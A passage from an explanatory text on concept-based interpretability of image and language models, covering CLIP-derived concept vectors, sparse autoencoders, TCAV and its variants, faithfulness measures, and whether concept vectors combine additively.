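Both methods need example photographs for every concept. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, can remove this need because it places images and texts in the same activation space. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) used CLIP to obtain concept vectors for classifiers that had never been trained on text.

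The analyst writes several captions that mention the concept, such as "a photo of a striped object", runs them through CLIP's text encoder and averages the results into one vector, q. A map then has to connect the two networks. The analyst runs a large set of unlabelled photographs through both and fits a matrix W and a vector d that make

‖Wz + d − c‖²

as small as possible on average, where z is the studied network's activation for a photograph and c is CLIP's. A map of this form, a matrix multiplication followed by a shift, is called affine. The strength of the concept in a new photograph is the cosine similarity between Wz + d and q. Canizales and colleagues add a correction, because CLIP's image and text activations lie in separate regions of the space. They subtract the average image activation from the images and the average text activation from the concept vectors before comparing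 them.

The map has to be fitted only once, and after that each new concept needs only a few captions. On RIVAL10, a collection of photographs in ten classes with labelled attributes such as "wheels", Moayeri and colleagues made their concept vectors without the attribute labels and reached an AUROC of 0.8. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) mapped ResNet-18 to CLIP on the same collection, and the map accounted for 79% of the variation in CLIP's activations on test photographs. They also checked whether the concept strengths made sense, for instance whether "wheels" scored higher than "wings" on photographs of trucks. For trucks, most of these comparisons came out as expected, except those involving "text".

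Mapping activations from one network's space to another's loses some information. Mangal and colleagues describe a photograph of a plane that CLIP recognised correctly and ResNet-18 labelled "ship". When they mapped ResNet-18's activation into CLIP's space, CLIP's classifier also chose "ship". Preserving such mistakes is useful for explaining ResNet-18, but the case also shows that the two spaces don't line up exactly.

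The map from the network to CLIP is enough for reading a concept, because q · (Wz + d) equals (Wᵀq) · z plus a constant, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. The caption therefore gives a reading direction, Wᵀq, in the studied network's own activations. Steering requires a second map, from CLIP back to the network. Moayeri and colleagues found that mapping text vectors in that direction worked less well, possibly because CLIP's activation vectors have fewer entries than those of most models they studied. Sadeghi and Becker found a similar difference between reading and steering when they used fitted maps to transfer directions from one language model to another. The probes kept 81 to 91% of their above-chance performance, while the mean differences kept 44 to 93% of their steering effect.

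Caption vectors suit an analyst with a long list of ordinary visual concepts and few labels. They are riskier for specialist terms, since the vector reflects how CLIP represents the word. The method also returns a vector for any phrase, even if the studied network never learned the concept, so it is still worth labelling a few photographs to test the result.

### Discovering vectors first and naming them afterwards

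An analyst who doesn't know which concepts matter can look for recurring patterns in the activations and name them later. Clustering methods group similar activations from many images or image patches, and people then look at what each group has in common. Matrix factorization approximates a table with one row of activations per image as the product of two smaller tables. One holds a limited number of concept vectors, and the other records how much of each vector every image contains.

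A sparse autoencoder does something similar with a small neural network. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, train one on the activations of a finished image classifier. For each activation z, it computes a longer list of numbers h, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

h = ReLU(A(z − b) + e)

ẑ = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₘdₘ

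ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix A, the constants b and e, and the vectors d₁ to dₘ are all learned. Each d is a candidate concept vector, and the h that goes with it is its strength in that image. Training minimises the average of

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₘ)

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises using many concepts at once (this λ is unrelated to the one in the steering study). Only a few of the h values should therefore be above zero for any one image, which makes each more likely to correspond to something a person can recognise.

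De Santis and colleagues used at most four candidates per number in the activation to keep the later labelling manageable. For ResNet-18, that would mean up to 2,048 candidates. Other researchers have used up to 256 per number. Many candidates are never active, or only very rarely. De Santis and colleagues removed these as long as the classifier, when given rebuilt activations, lost no more than about 1% of its recovered performance.

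GPT-4.1, a language model that can process images, then named the remaining candidates. For each one, it received ten images that activated the candidate strongly, with the responsible regions highlighted, and ten that did not activate it. Half of the second ten were chosen for their similarity to the first ten, so that the name would have to capture the difference. De Santis and colleagues treat each name as a hypothesis, so they had the model label up to 1,000 images per concept and trained new concept detectors on those labels.

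Discovery can reveal a concept that nobody thought of, such as the watermark on photographs of safes. It is less convenient for a zoologist who already has a question about stripes, because the discovered vectors may not include one that matches the zoologist's definition. People also have to name and test a discovered vector before they can use it in a question, whereas a probe starts from a concept they have already defined.

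### When one direction is not enough

The linear assumption can fail completely. In some layer, for example, horizontal stripes might push a number up to +2 and vertical stripes push it down to −2, while photographs without stripes stay near 0. The mean difference between striped and unstriped photographs would be zero, and no single threshold would separate them, even though the number is enough to tell whether a photograph has stripes. Concept activation regions handle such cases by describing a concept as a region with a curved boundary. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the computing time for these regions grows with the square of the number of random examples, while for ordinary concept vectors it grows in proportion to that number. A region also has no single direction to steer along.

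More often, a direction exists but means something slightly different from its label. Nicolson and colleagues studied three ways in which this happens, using both photographs and artificial images in which they controlled the colour, shape, texture and position of every object:

- **Layers.** A vector for stripes at one layer generally doesn't have the same effect on the network as the vector for stripes at a later layer. A finding at one layer therefore doesn't automatically hold for the whole network.
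- **Entanglement.** A vector trained on "striped" can also respond to "red" if the two go together in the examples or in the network, much as in concept leakage.
- **Position.** If the stripes in the examples are always on the left, the vector can stand for "stripes on the left".

They recommend making vectors at several layers, comparing the vectors of related concepts to find unexpected similarities, and mapping where in the image each vector responds. The dependence on position can be useful, because an analyst with one vector for stripes on the left and another for stripes on the right can test whether the network treats the two alike.

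### How the examples change the vector

In 2023, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues showed in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that a concept's vector can depend heavily on the photographs used to make it. They took one ResNet-18 network, trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and cornfields, and made vectors for the same 32 concepts from two labelled collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The vectors detected their concepts well within their own collections, with a mean AUROC of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1. For "rock" it was −0.024, which is nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would also have a similarity close to zero.

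The collections contain different kinds of scenes. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the Pascal photographs and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. In a related test, Ramaswamy and colleagues described the network's predictions as a weighted sum of concepts. "Dog" was among the top concepts for cornfields when they used Pascal, but not when they used ADE20k. They advise using example photographs that resemble those the network was trained on.

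The photographs without the concept also affect what the vector means. Nicolson and colleagues re-examined a study of skin cancer diagnosis and found that changing this set could change a vector's meaning substantially. The plain horses among the zoologist's labelled photographs therefore belong in this set, so that the vector doesn't stand for horse-like animals.

Part of the problem comes from random sampling. Wenkmann and Garreau later proved, under mild conditions, that the variance of a concept vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. They confirmed this with N between 10 and 300 for images, text, tables and models that combine images with text. For a stable vector, they recommend using the mean difference with as many random examples as is practical. However, their analysis keeps the concept examples fixed. If all the striped photographs show zebras,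 adding random photographs will make the vector more stable, but it will still represent the wrong concept.

### Checking a vector before using it

**Held-out accuracy.** With 60 striped and 60 random photographs and 512 numbers per activation, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two sets perfectly, even if the labels are shuffled. Accuracy on the training examples therefore doesn't show that the vector represents stripes, and the analyst has to test it on photographs that weren't used to make it. Accuracy can also mislead when the test set is unbalanced. Among 50 striped photographs and 950 others, a classifier that always answers "not striped" is right 95% of the time. Using AUROC, or a test set with equal numbers of striped and other photographs, avoids this problem.

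If the score is low, the network may not encode the concept at that layer, or may not encode it as a direction. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that many concepts used in explanations were harder to learn from a network's activations than the classes they were supposed to explain, which makes it doubtful that the network uses those concepts to recognise the classes. They argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that a high score indicates only that the network encodes the concept, and that sensitivity scores address whether a prediction uses it.

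**Random-example controls.** The analyst repeats the procedure with two sets of random photographs in place of the striped and unstriped ones. Held-out accuracy should be about 50%, and a much higher figure suggests a fault, such as copies of the same photograph in the training and test sets. Random vectors also provide a baseline for steering. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards saying that they didn't know the answer. On questions the models had answered wrongly and with little certainty, the share of such replies rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. A random direction with the same side effects on neutral text raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, so part of the effect came from disturbing the models, whatever the direction.

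Schmalwasser and colleagues averaged their results over 30 fresh samples of random photographs. The zoologist can do the same and compute the cosine similarity between the resulting vectors. If they differ widely, more random photographs should help. The zoologist should also make vectors from a second source of striped photographs, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did with their two collections. If the vectors from each source agree among themselves but not with those from the other source, adding random photographs won't fix the disagreement, and the zoologist needs to look at what else the striped photographs in each source have in common.

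## Asking about one concept

Once a vector for stripes has passed these checks, the zoologist can ask whether stripes affect the classifier's zebra score. Kim and colleagues devised TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors") to answer such questions. It tests whether the zebra score would rise or fall if the activation of a zebra photograph moved very slightly towards "striped".

### From slopes to a score

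Let z be a photograph's activation at the chosen layer, g(z) the zebra score that the later layers compute from it, and v the concept vector, scaled to length 1. The photograph's sensitivity to stripes is

S = [g(z + εv) − g(z)] / ε, for a vanishingly small ε

This is a directional derivative, the slope of the zebra score along v. Analysts compute it as a dot product:

S = ∇g(z) · v

The gradient ∇g(z) lists how fast the zebra score changes with each number in the activation. The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs with a positive slope:

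TCAV = (zebra photographs with S > 0) / (all zebra photographs)

Suppose a layer computes two numbers and the stripes vector is (0.6, 0.8). For photograph A, the gradient of the zebra score is (2, 1), so the slope along the vector is S = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. Moving the photograph's activation by 0.01 along the vector raises its zebra score by about 0.02. The table gives the slopes for five photographs, and the last column repeats the calculation with a slightly different vector, (0.8, 0.6).

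| Photograph | Gradient | S with (0.6, 0.8) | S with (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| B | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| C | (3, −1) | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| D | (1, −1) | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| E | (−2, 1) | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| TCAV score | | 0.6 | 0.8 |

With the first vector, three of the five slopes are positive, which gives a score of 0.6. A score of 1 means that more stripes would raise the zebra score of every photograph, and a score near 0.5 means that stripes have no consistent effect. Only the sign of each slope matters, so a slope of 0.001 counts as much as photograph A's slope of 2.0.

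The TCAV score also depends on the choice of layer. ResNet-18's last layer computes the zebra score as a weighted sum, so the gradient there is the same list of weights for every photograph. Every photograph therefore has the same slope, and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. Scores between 0 and 1 arise at earlier layers, where the rest of the computation isn't a weighted sum.

### Testing against random directions

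A vector can be computed from any folder of photographs, and every vector has a score. In the example, the direction (0.8, −0.6) also scores 0.6, even though it is perpendicular to the stripes vector.

Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, with a fresh set of random photographs each time. A t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value expected from random directions. Suppose ten runs have an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The test statistic is

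t = (0.7 − 0.5) / (0.15 / √10) = 4.2

This is well above the threshold of about 2.7 (for a 5% significance level, which Kim and colleagues halve to allow for two tests). An average of 0.55 would give 1.1 and fail, but with 500 runs and the same spread it would give 7.5 and pass. With enough runs, a concept can therefore pass with a score barely different from 0.5. It can also pass with badly chosen examples, because every run uses the same concept photographs.

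Kim and colleagues tested two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, and found that "red" mattered for fire engines and "striped" for zebras. "Female" was also highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender. At one layer, vectors for "dotted" had high scores for zebras, but the significance test removed them.

They also tested a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the concepts that doctors use in diagnosis scored high. For grade 1, a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade also scored fairly high, and the model often graded mild (grade 1) cases as moderate. The doctor who reviewed the results wanted to tell the model to give this sign less weight.

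Many of their published scores come from relative vectors, which separate examples of one concept from examples of related concepts instead of from random photographs. A relative vector for stripes, trained against dots and meshes, points towards "striped rather than dotted or meshed". Relative vectors help with fine distinctions, but they compare concepts rather than combine them.

### Votes that flip

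The two stripes vectors in the table could come from the same concept photographs and two random samples. Only photograph D's slope changes sign, from −0.2 to 0.2, but this raises the TCAV score from 0.6 to 0.8. Wenkmann and Garreau showed that such flips can persist however many random photographs the analyst uses. The concept vector becomes more stable with more random photographs, but in most of their experiments the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant. They attribute this largely to photographs whose slope is close to zero. They advise dividing the random photographs among several runs and averaging the scores, which reduces the variance in proportion to the number of runs.

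Schnoor and colleagues dispute that advice in their 2026 work on α-TCAV. Dividing the photographs makes each vector less precise, so individual votes are wrong more often and the average moves towards 0.5. They use all the examples for one vector and replace each yes-or-no vote with a graded one:

vote = Φ(κS / τ)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the photograph's slope when the analyst redraws the examples, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and 0 to 0.5. The constant κ sets how sharply the vote responds. As κ grows, the votes become yes-or-no again, giving the original TCAV.

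Suppose redrawing the examples makes each entry of the stripes vector vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. For photograph D, τ is 0.2 times the length of its gradient, or 0.28. With κ = 1, photograph D's vote is 0.24 for the first vector and 0.76 for the second, where TCAV would give 0 and 1. The score for all five photographs rises from 0.67 to 0.75, which is less than half the change in the TCAV score.

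Schnoor and colleagues single out two values of κ. With κ = 1, the vote is the probability that the true slope is positive, if the errors follow a normal distribution and all slopes were equally plausible beforehand. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the vote has the same average as TCAV over s separate runs. The table applies their formulas to one photograph with s = 5. The first column of figures assumes that the photograph's true slope for stripes is zero. The second assumes that it is two standard deviations above zero, with the standard deviation measured using all the examples in one vector.

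| Method | Variance of the vote, no true effect | Average vote, clear positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV, one vector | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| TCAV, average of five vectors | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| α-TCAV, κ = 1/2 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| α-TCAV, κ = 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

Setting κ to 1/2 gives the same average as five runs, with about a third less variance and only one vector to train. Setting it to 1 gives more decisive votes, but they vary more when there is no effect. The variances in the first column don't shrink as the analyst adds examples, because α-TCAV divides the slope by its error, which does shrink. The graded vote makes the flips smaller, but when a photograph's true slope is zero, its vote still varies between runs.

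Schnoor and colleagues tested the methods on a ResNet-18 network with bird photographs, using ten attributes, ten classes and 250 redraws of the examples per setting. Across redraws, the original TCAV varied most and α-TCAV with κ = 1/2 varied least. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so α-TCAV mainly improves the estimate of uncertainty. The choice of examples could matter more, because some attributes are common in some species and rare in others, and a vector for such an attribute partly stands for the species. When the researchers compared birds with and without an attribute within each species, the share of positive slopes could differ considerably from the share for all the birds pooled.

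### Measuring whether the scores are faithful

A stable score can still misdescribe the network. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) define an explanation as faithful if a separate calculation, called a surrogate, can use it to reproduce the network's output. The explanation's error is the average gap between the two outputs. They argue that the surrogate should be simple because it stands for the reasoning a reader has to do to get from the explanation to the prediction.

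Kumar and Ahuja examined methods that discover concept vectors automatically and give each one an importance weight for each class. Many earlier evaluations of these methods used deletion, which means removing the most important concepts first and measuring how much the network's performance falls. They object that nobody knows how to remove a concept cleanly. Setting its strength to zero may leave part of it in place or disturb other concepts. The edited activation may also be unlike any that a real photograph produces, and the network can behave erratically on such activations.

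The other evaluations rebuild the activation from the concepts and pass it to the rest of the network. One of them, from the discovery method ConceptSHAP, trains an additional network with about a million weights to do this. Kumar and Ahuja examined two of these evaluations. Neither uses the importance weights, so errors in those weights can't affect the result. Both also measure errors only on the correct or predicted class.

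Their replacement, SURF, multiplies each concept's strength by its importance weight and sums the products to get each class score. It then compares all the scores, and the softmax probabilities computed from them, with the network's own. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the network gives "zebra" 0.9 and "horse" 0.1, and the explanation gives 0.6 and 0.4, the error is 0.3, although both predict "zebra".

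To check the measures, Kumar and Ahuja applied them to explanations whose quality they knew in advance. The explanations were of a ResNet-50 that sorted photographs into object categories. The perfect explanation consisted of the final layer's weights. They then randomized the importance weights, and finally the concept vectors as well.

- **The evaluation from ICE**, another discovery method, gave a perfect result for the perfect explanation, and the same perfect result when the importance weights were random.
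- **The evaluation from ConceptSHAP** matched the network's label on 9% of photographs with the perfect explanation, and on 98% with the completely random one.
- **SURF's** probability error rose from 0 for the perfect explanation to 0.86 with random weights and 0.88 with random vectors too.

Even with random weights, SURF's surrogate matched the network's label 97.5% of the time, so agreement on the label is a weak test of faithfulness.

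Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven discovery methods, with five concepts per class. The most faithful, a sparse autoencoder, had a probability error of 0.195. ICE matched the network's label on 98.9% of photographs but had an error of 0.63. They conclude that none of the seven is faithful. Their measure applies only to the final layer, where adding up contributions matches the network's own computation. They leave earlier layers to future work.

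Another way to check a concept score is to change the concept in the input and see how the network's output changes. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, did this with synthetic texts, including job applicants' personal statements. They specified how concepts such as gender, education and work experience influence one another, then had GPT-4o, a language model, write each text from a set of concept values. To change one concept, they also updated the concepts that depend on it and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same persona and template. The resulting change in the tested model's prediction was the reference effect for checking scores.

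Because different methods score concepts on different scales, they introduced order-faithfulness, which measures how often an explanation ranks two concept changes in the same order as their reference effects. A perfect explanation scores 1, and guessing the order would score about 0.5. An erasure method called LEACE scored 0.46 on the one dataset where they could use it. The best method scored 0.74. It finds a similar existing text in which the concept has the new value and compares the model's predictions for the two texts, without editing activations. They also tested ConceptSHAP combined with TCAV on rankings of whole concepts. In the two cases they list, it found only one of the three most influential concepts.

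These results may underrate methods that isolate one concept. If gender influences education, the reference effect of changing gender includes the effect of the resulting change in education. A method that measured the effect of gender alone could therefore get a low score even if it described the model accurately.

### Why one-concept answers don't add up

Even perfectly accurate one-concept scores would not be enough to answer a multi-concept question. Let a and b be the strengths of "striped" and "horse-shaped", each either 0 or 1, and consider two networks that compute a zebra score from them:

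- AND: score = ab
- OR: score = a + b − ab

For a photograph with both concepts, each network gives a score of 1. The slope for stripes is b in the AND network and 1 − b in the OR network, so it depends on the other concept. Kůr and colleagues compare three ways to score a single concept. The first multiplies the slope by the concept's strength. Occlusion measures how much the output falls when the concept is set to zero, and insertion measures how much it rises when the concept is added to an input that contains no concepts.

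| With a = b = 1 | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 1 |
| Slope times strength, each concept | 1 | 0 |
| Occlusion, each concept | 1 | 0 |
| Insertion, each concept | 0 | 1 |
| Fall in the score after erasing both | 1 | 1 |

For the AND network, the occlusion scores add up to 2, although erasing both concepts lowers the output by only 1. For the OR network, they add up to 0, although erasing both concepts removes the whole output. Insertion scores add up to too little for AND and too much for OR. Kůr and colleagues prove that the three methods agree, and that their scores add up exactly, when the part of the network after the concepts is a weighted sum plus a constant. For other networks, they prove an upper bound on the discrepancy that depends on how fast the slopes can change. In both toy networks the bound is 2, twice the whole output, while the actual discrepancy is 1. In their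 own tests with a nonlinear step, the bound was hundreds to thousands of times larger than the actual error, so it would rarely show that the scores are accurate.

No combination of the slopes and single erasures would let the zoologist distinguish a classifier that ignores both concepts from one that depends entirely on having at least one of them. A network that outputs 1 for every photograph has the same slopes and single-erasure results as the OR network. Erasing both concepts leaves the first network's output at 1 but changes the OR network's output to 0.

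TCAV counts only positive slopes, so for photographs with both concepts it gives stripes a score of 0 in the OR network, the same score it gives a concept that always lowers the zebra score. α-TCAV counts a zero gradient as 0.5, so it at least correctly classes stripes as neutral for those photographs.

An explanation that adds up weighted concepts, as SURF's surrogate does, can't separate AND from OR either. Over the four combinations of a and b, the best-fitting sums are

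AND ≈ 0.5a + 0.5b − 0.25

OR ≈ 0.5a + 0.5b + 0.25

Both are wrong by 0.25 on every combination. They differ only in the constant, so a list of importance weights would be the same for both networks.

### What one-concept questions can settle

Erasing one concept gives a clear answer when it changes the prediction. If erasing stripes changes the label "zebra", the prediction needed stripes, given everything else in that photograph. If erasing only the horse shape also changes the label, the prediction needed that too. Two one-concept tests can therefore show that the classifier needs both, as they would for the AND network, but only if the vectors are free of concept leakage. They would not show whether stripes and a horse shape are enough without, say, grass.

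A slope measures only the effect of a small increase in a concept while the rest of the activation stays the same. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, the AND network's slope is 0.1 for a and 0.9 for b, so the nearly absent concept has the steeper slope. Slopes are useful for finding unexpected influences, such as "female" for aprons, and for following a concept through the layers. In Kim and colleagues' tests, stripes influenced the zebra class at earlier layers, while the influence of a racial concept on "ping-pong ball" grew stronger towards the output.

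Contributions do add up at the final layer, where the class score is a weighted sum. The zoologist can say how much of the zebra score comes from each direction in those 512 numbers, but not how much of the probability, because the softmax isn't a weighted sum. Even then, one of the 512 numbers may already respond only to striped horses, which would mean an earlier layer combined the two concepts.

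A test that finds no effect is much less conclusive. If the label stays "zebra" after the zoologist erases stripes, the classifier may ignore stripes or may work like the OR network, and only erasing both concepts together can tell these apart.

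## Combining concepts inside the network

Some questions require a vector for the combination itself. To detect or steer "striped horse", the zoologist could collect photographs of striped horses and make a concept vector from them. Doing this for every combination quickly becomes a lot of work, since 20 concepts give 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Computing the vector for a combination from the vectors of its parts would take less work, for example "small white bird" from "small bird" and "white bird". Researchers call a representation compositional if a fixed rule makes this possible, and the rule they have tested most is addition.

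### Adding the parts

Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, define additive concept vectors as follows. Let R(c) be the vector for concept c. The vectors are compositional if

R(white and small) = w₁R(white) + w₂R(small)

for some positive weights w₁ and w₂. They score a photograph for a concept by the cosine similarity between its activation and the concept vector. The score for the combination is then a weighted sum of the scores for the parts. If the two vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and both weights are 1, the combined score is (s₁ + s₂)/√2.

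A sum lets a strong score on one concept make up for a weak score on the other. Suppose a zebra in fog scores 0.5 for stripes and 0.5 for horse shape, while a striped deckchair scores 0.9 and 0.2. Their sums, divided by √2, are 0.71 and 0.78, so the deckchair ranks above the zebra as a striped horse. Taking the smaller of the two scores gives 0.5 for the zebra and 0.2 for the deckchair, which puts the zebra first. The sum is more useful for steering, which needs a single direction to move along.

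Addition works if stripes shift the activation by the same vector whatever else the photograph shows. The zoologist can check this with four folders of photographs. Suppose the average activations at some layer, which computes three numbers, are these:

| Photographs | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither concept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Striped, not horse-shaped | 2 | 0 | 0 |
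| Horse-shaped, not striped | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Among things that aren't horse-shaped, stripes shift the activation by (2, 0, 0). Among horses the shift is (2, 0, 3), because the third number responds only to striped horses. Adding the two separate shifts gives (2, 2, 0), which misses the third number. If the later layers compute the zebra score from that number, steering along the sum will have no effect on the score, and the zoologist will need a vector made from striped horses after all. The general check is to compute

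leftover = m(both) − m(stripes only) − m(horse shape only) + m(neither)

where m is the average activation of a folder. Here the leftover is (0, 0, 3). A leftover close to zero means that the sum is a good substitute for a separate vector.

### Why the parts should be perpendicular

Stein and colleagues group concepts into attributes, such as colour or shape, whose values exclude one another. An object can be red and a sphere, but it can't be red and blue all over. In CLIP's activations, they found that colour vectors were nearly perpendicular to shape vectors but not to each other. The second finding follows from subtracting the overall average when making the vectors, which makes the colour vectors add up to zero if each colour has the same number of photographs. If three vectors of equal length add up to zero, any two of them have a cosine similarity of −0.5.

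Stein and colleagues give a theorem for the first finding. They assume that the vector for every combination ("red sphere", "blue cube" and so on) is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in every entry. The vector for "red" is the average over all the red combinations, minus the overall average, and the vector for "sphere" is computed the same way from the sphere combinations. In a space with many dimensions, the vectors for "red" and "sphere" are then nearly perpendicular with high probability. This is because random vectors in such a space are nearly perpendicular, so almost all the cross terms in the dot product of "red" and "sphere" disappear. Four squared lengths remain, each close to the number of dimensions d, and they nearly cancel, as d − d − d + d.

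The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the vectors are random. If they are drawn independently, a red sphere resembles a red cube no more than it resembles a blue cube, so the combinations have no additive structure. With three colours and three shapes, adding a colour vector and a shape vector would account for only about half of the variation among the nine combinations. With ten of each, it would account for about 18%. One would therefore expect perpendicular averages even when the combinations are not sums of colour and shape vectors, so the theorem can't explain why a trained network would represent combinations as sums.

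A newer argument, from Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, does not use random vectors. It concerns linear probes for several yes-or-no concepts, trained on photographs that show only some of the combinations. They argue that a useful network must allow these probes to represent every combination, classify the unseen combinations correctly, and give the same probabilities when trained on a different permitted set of combinations. For probes trained by the standard method, they prove that every activation must then be a sum of vectors, one for each concept, and that the shift each concept produces must be perpendicular to the shifts of the others. The converse also holds.

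Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, but under these conditions 20 vectors describe them all. Eleven combinations can be enough for training, one as a starting point and ten that each change a single concept from it. The third requirement is the most demanding, and Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation, since retraining on different data rarely gives identical probabilities.

Real networks only partly meet the conditions. Uselis and colleagues tested several versions each of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three families of image models, on image collections that systematically vary concepts such as shape, colour and position. Within the part of the activations that the probes used, sums of concept vectors accounted for 40 to 60% of the variation, compared with 12 to 42% for a random baseline. The shifts for different concepts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, compared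 with 0.32 in an untrained network. Models whose activations were closer to sums also did better on combinations that the probes had not seen in training. For the zoologist, a vector computed by addition is therefore a reasonable first guess, but it still needs the four-folder check.

### Tests on labelled examples

In 2024, Stein and colleagues tested whether scores for the parts could predict the combination. They used computer-drawn images of single objects in three colours and three shapes, photographs of birds in three colours and three sizes, and true or false statements about three topics. They ran the images through CLIP and the statements through Llama-2 13B Chat, a language model. They got a vector for each concept and each combination by averaging the activations of its labelled examples. They then used a linear model to detect each combination from only the scores for its parts.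 They measured the result by mean average precision, which is 1 if, for every combination, the examples that have it rank above all the others.

| Vectors | Simple shapes | Birds | True or false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of labelled examples | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
| Compositional concept extraction | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 |
| Best earlier discovery method | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.551 |
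| Random vectors | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.461 |

The labelled vectors combined perfectly for coloured shapes, which are a simple case. They did less well for birds, and for the statements they did only slightly better than random vectors. Truth and topic may have been harder to combine because a statement's truth depends on its content, whereas a ball's colour doesn't depend on its shape.

Compositional concept extraction is the researchers' own method for discovering concepts without labels. It looks for a small subspace, meaning a set of directions, in which the activations fall into clear clusters. It takes the centres of the clusters as the concepts of one attribute, removes that subspace from the activations, and repeats the search in what is left. Vectors from different rounds are therefore perpendicular. The method gave excellent results on the simple shapes, but three earlier methods scored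 slightly higher on the birds, and one did on the statements. It did better than the earlier methods on all three collections on two other measures: how well the vectors rebuilt the activations and how closely they matched the labelled vectors.

Combinations need their own test because vectors that detect "striped" and "horse-shaped" well separately may not add up to anything useful. The concepts that one earlier method found in the simple shapes detected their labels well, with an average AUROC of up to 0.907, but the method's mean average precision for combinations was only 0.780.

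Stein and colleagues also name cases that addition can't handle. For example, "hot dog" doesn't mean a dog that is hot. Addition also ignores how concepts are grouped, so it can't distinguish "(small blue) car" from "small (blue car)".

### Adding words and phrases

Text offers more combinations to test. An embedding model turns a text of any length into a vector, a single list of numbers, so it is easy to compare the vector for "red ball" with the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball". *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) tested six rules for predicting the vector of a compound such as "bookstore" from the vectors of its two words, using nearly 9,000 English compounds. Adding the two vectors gave an average cosine similarity to the compound's true vector of 0.85 for Google's and Mistral's embedding models and 0.61 for OpenAI's. The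 best rule, a regression fitted to the data, reached 0.92 for Google's model, 0.91 for Mistral's and 0.77 for OpenAI's. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry, which one might expect to behave like a logical "and", gave similarities of about zero.

Addition worked equally well for 10,000 invented compounds such as "zoodough". It also worked for adjectives paired with nouns. For Google's and Mistral's models, the sum of "red" and "ball" was almost as close to "red ball" as the phrase "red-colored ball" was.

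However, a high cosine similarity can mean very little. BERT, an older language model, scored 0.89 for simple addition, higher than any of the three newer models, but its activations for random pairs of compounds were also very similar. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) found an extreme case in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*. Before any training, BERT's sentence vectors had a similarity of 0.988 to the additive predictions, and the similarity was the same when the researchers shuffled the labels.

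Guo and colleagues compare their results throughout with results from shuffled labels. They took 2,458 sentences in which people ask for things like cinema tickets, each labelled with three or four concepts such as "location", "genre" or "theater name", giving 90 different combinations. They left out one combination at a time, fitted one vector per concept to the rest, and predicted the average embedding of the missing combination by adding up the vectors for its concepts. The similarity between the predicted and true averages was 0.78 for both a sentence model called SBERT and an OpenAI embedding model, compared with 0.49 for shuffled labels. The true combination was among the five nearest to the prediction 59% and 57% of the time, respectively, against about 4% with shuffled labels. The sums therefore contain a lot of information about combinations left out of the fitting, but the true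 combination is not among the five nearest in about four cases out of ten.

The two papers disagree about where additivity comes from. Because invented compounds did as well as real ones, Nagar and colleagues conclude that it comes from the models' design, not their training. But Guo and colleagues found no additivity in BERT before training and a clear advantage over shuffled labels after 20,000 training steps. The result for invented compounds doesn't rule out training as the source, because a model can learn a general way of combining words during training and then apply it to words that weren't in its training data.

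How well addition works also depends on the layer. In SBERT, additive predictions were best at the fourth and fifth of its six layers, where similarity was 0.94, compared with 0.78 at the last. Part of this fall reflects a general drop in similarity, since the shuffled figure fell from 0.83 to 0.49. The share of combinations among the nearest five also fell, from as high as 66% to 59%.

### "And" and "not" for whole subspaces

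So far every concept has been a single direction. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, represent a concept by a whole set of directions and combine these sets with versions of "and", "or" and "not". They borrow a tool that Herbert Jaeger developed for recurrent neural networks. A conceptor is a matrix that lets through the directions a concept uses and damps the rest. Given N activations x₁, …, x_N from examples of the concept, the calculation is

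R = (x₁x₁ᵀ + … + x_Nx_Nᵀ) / N

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹

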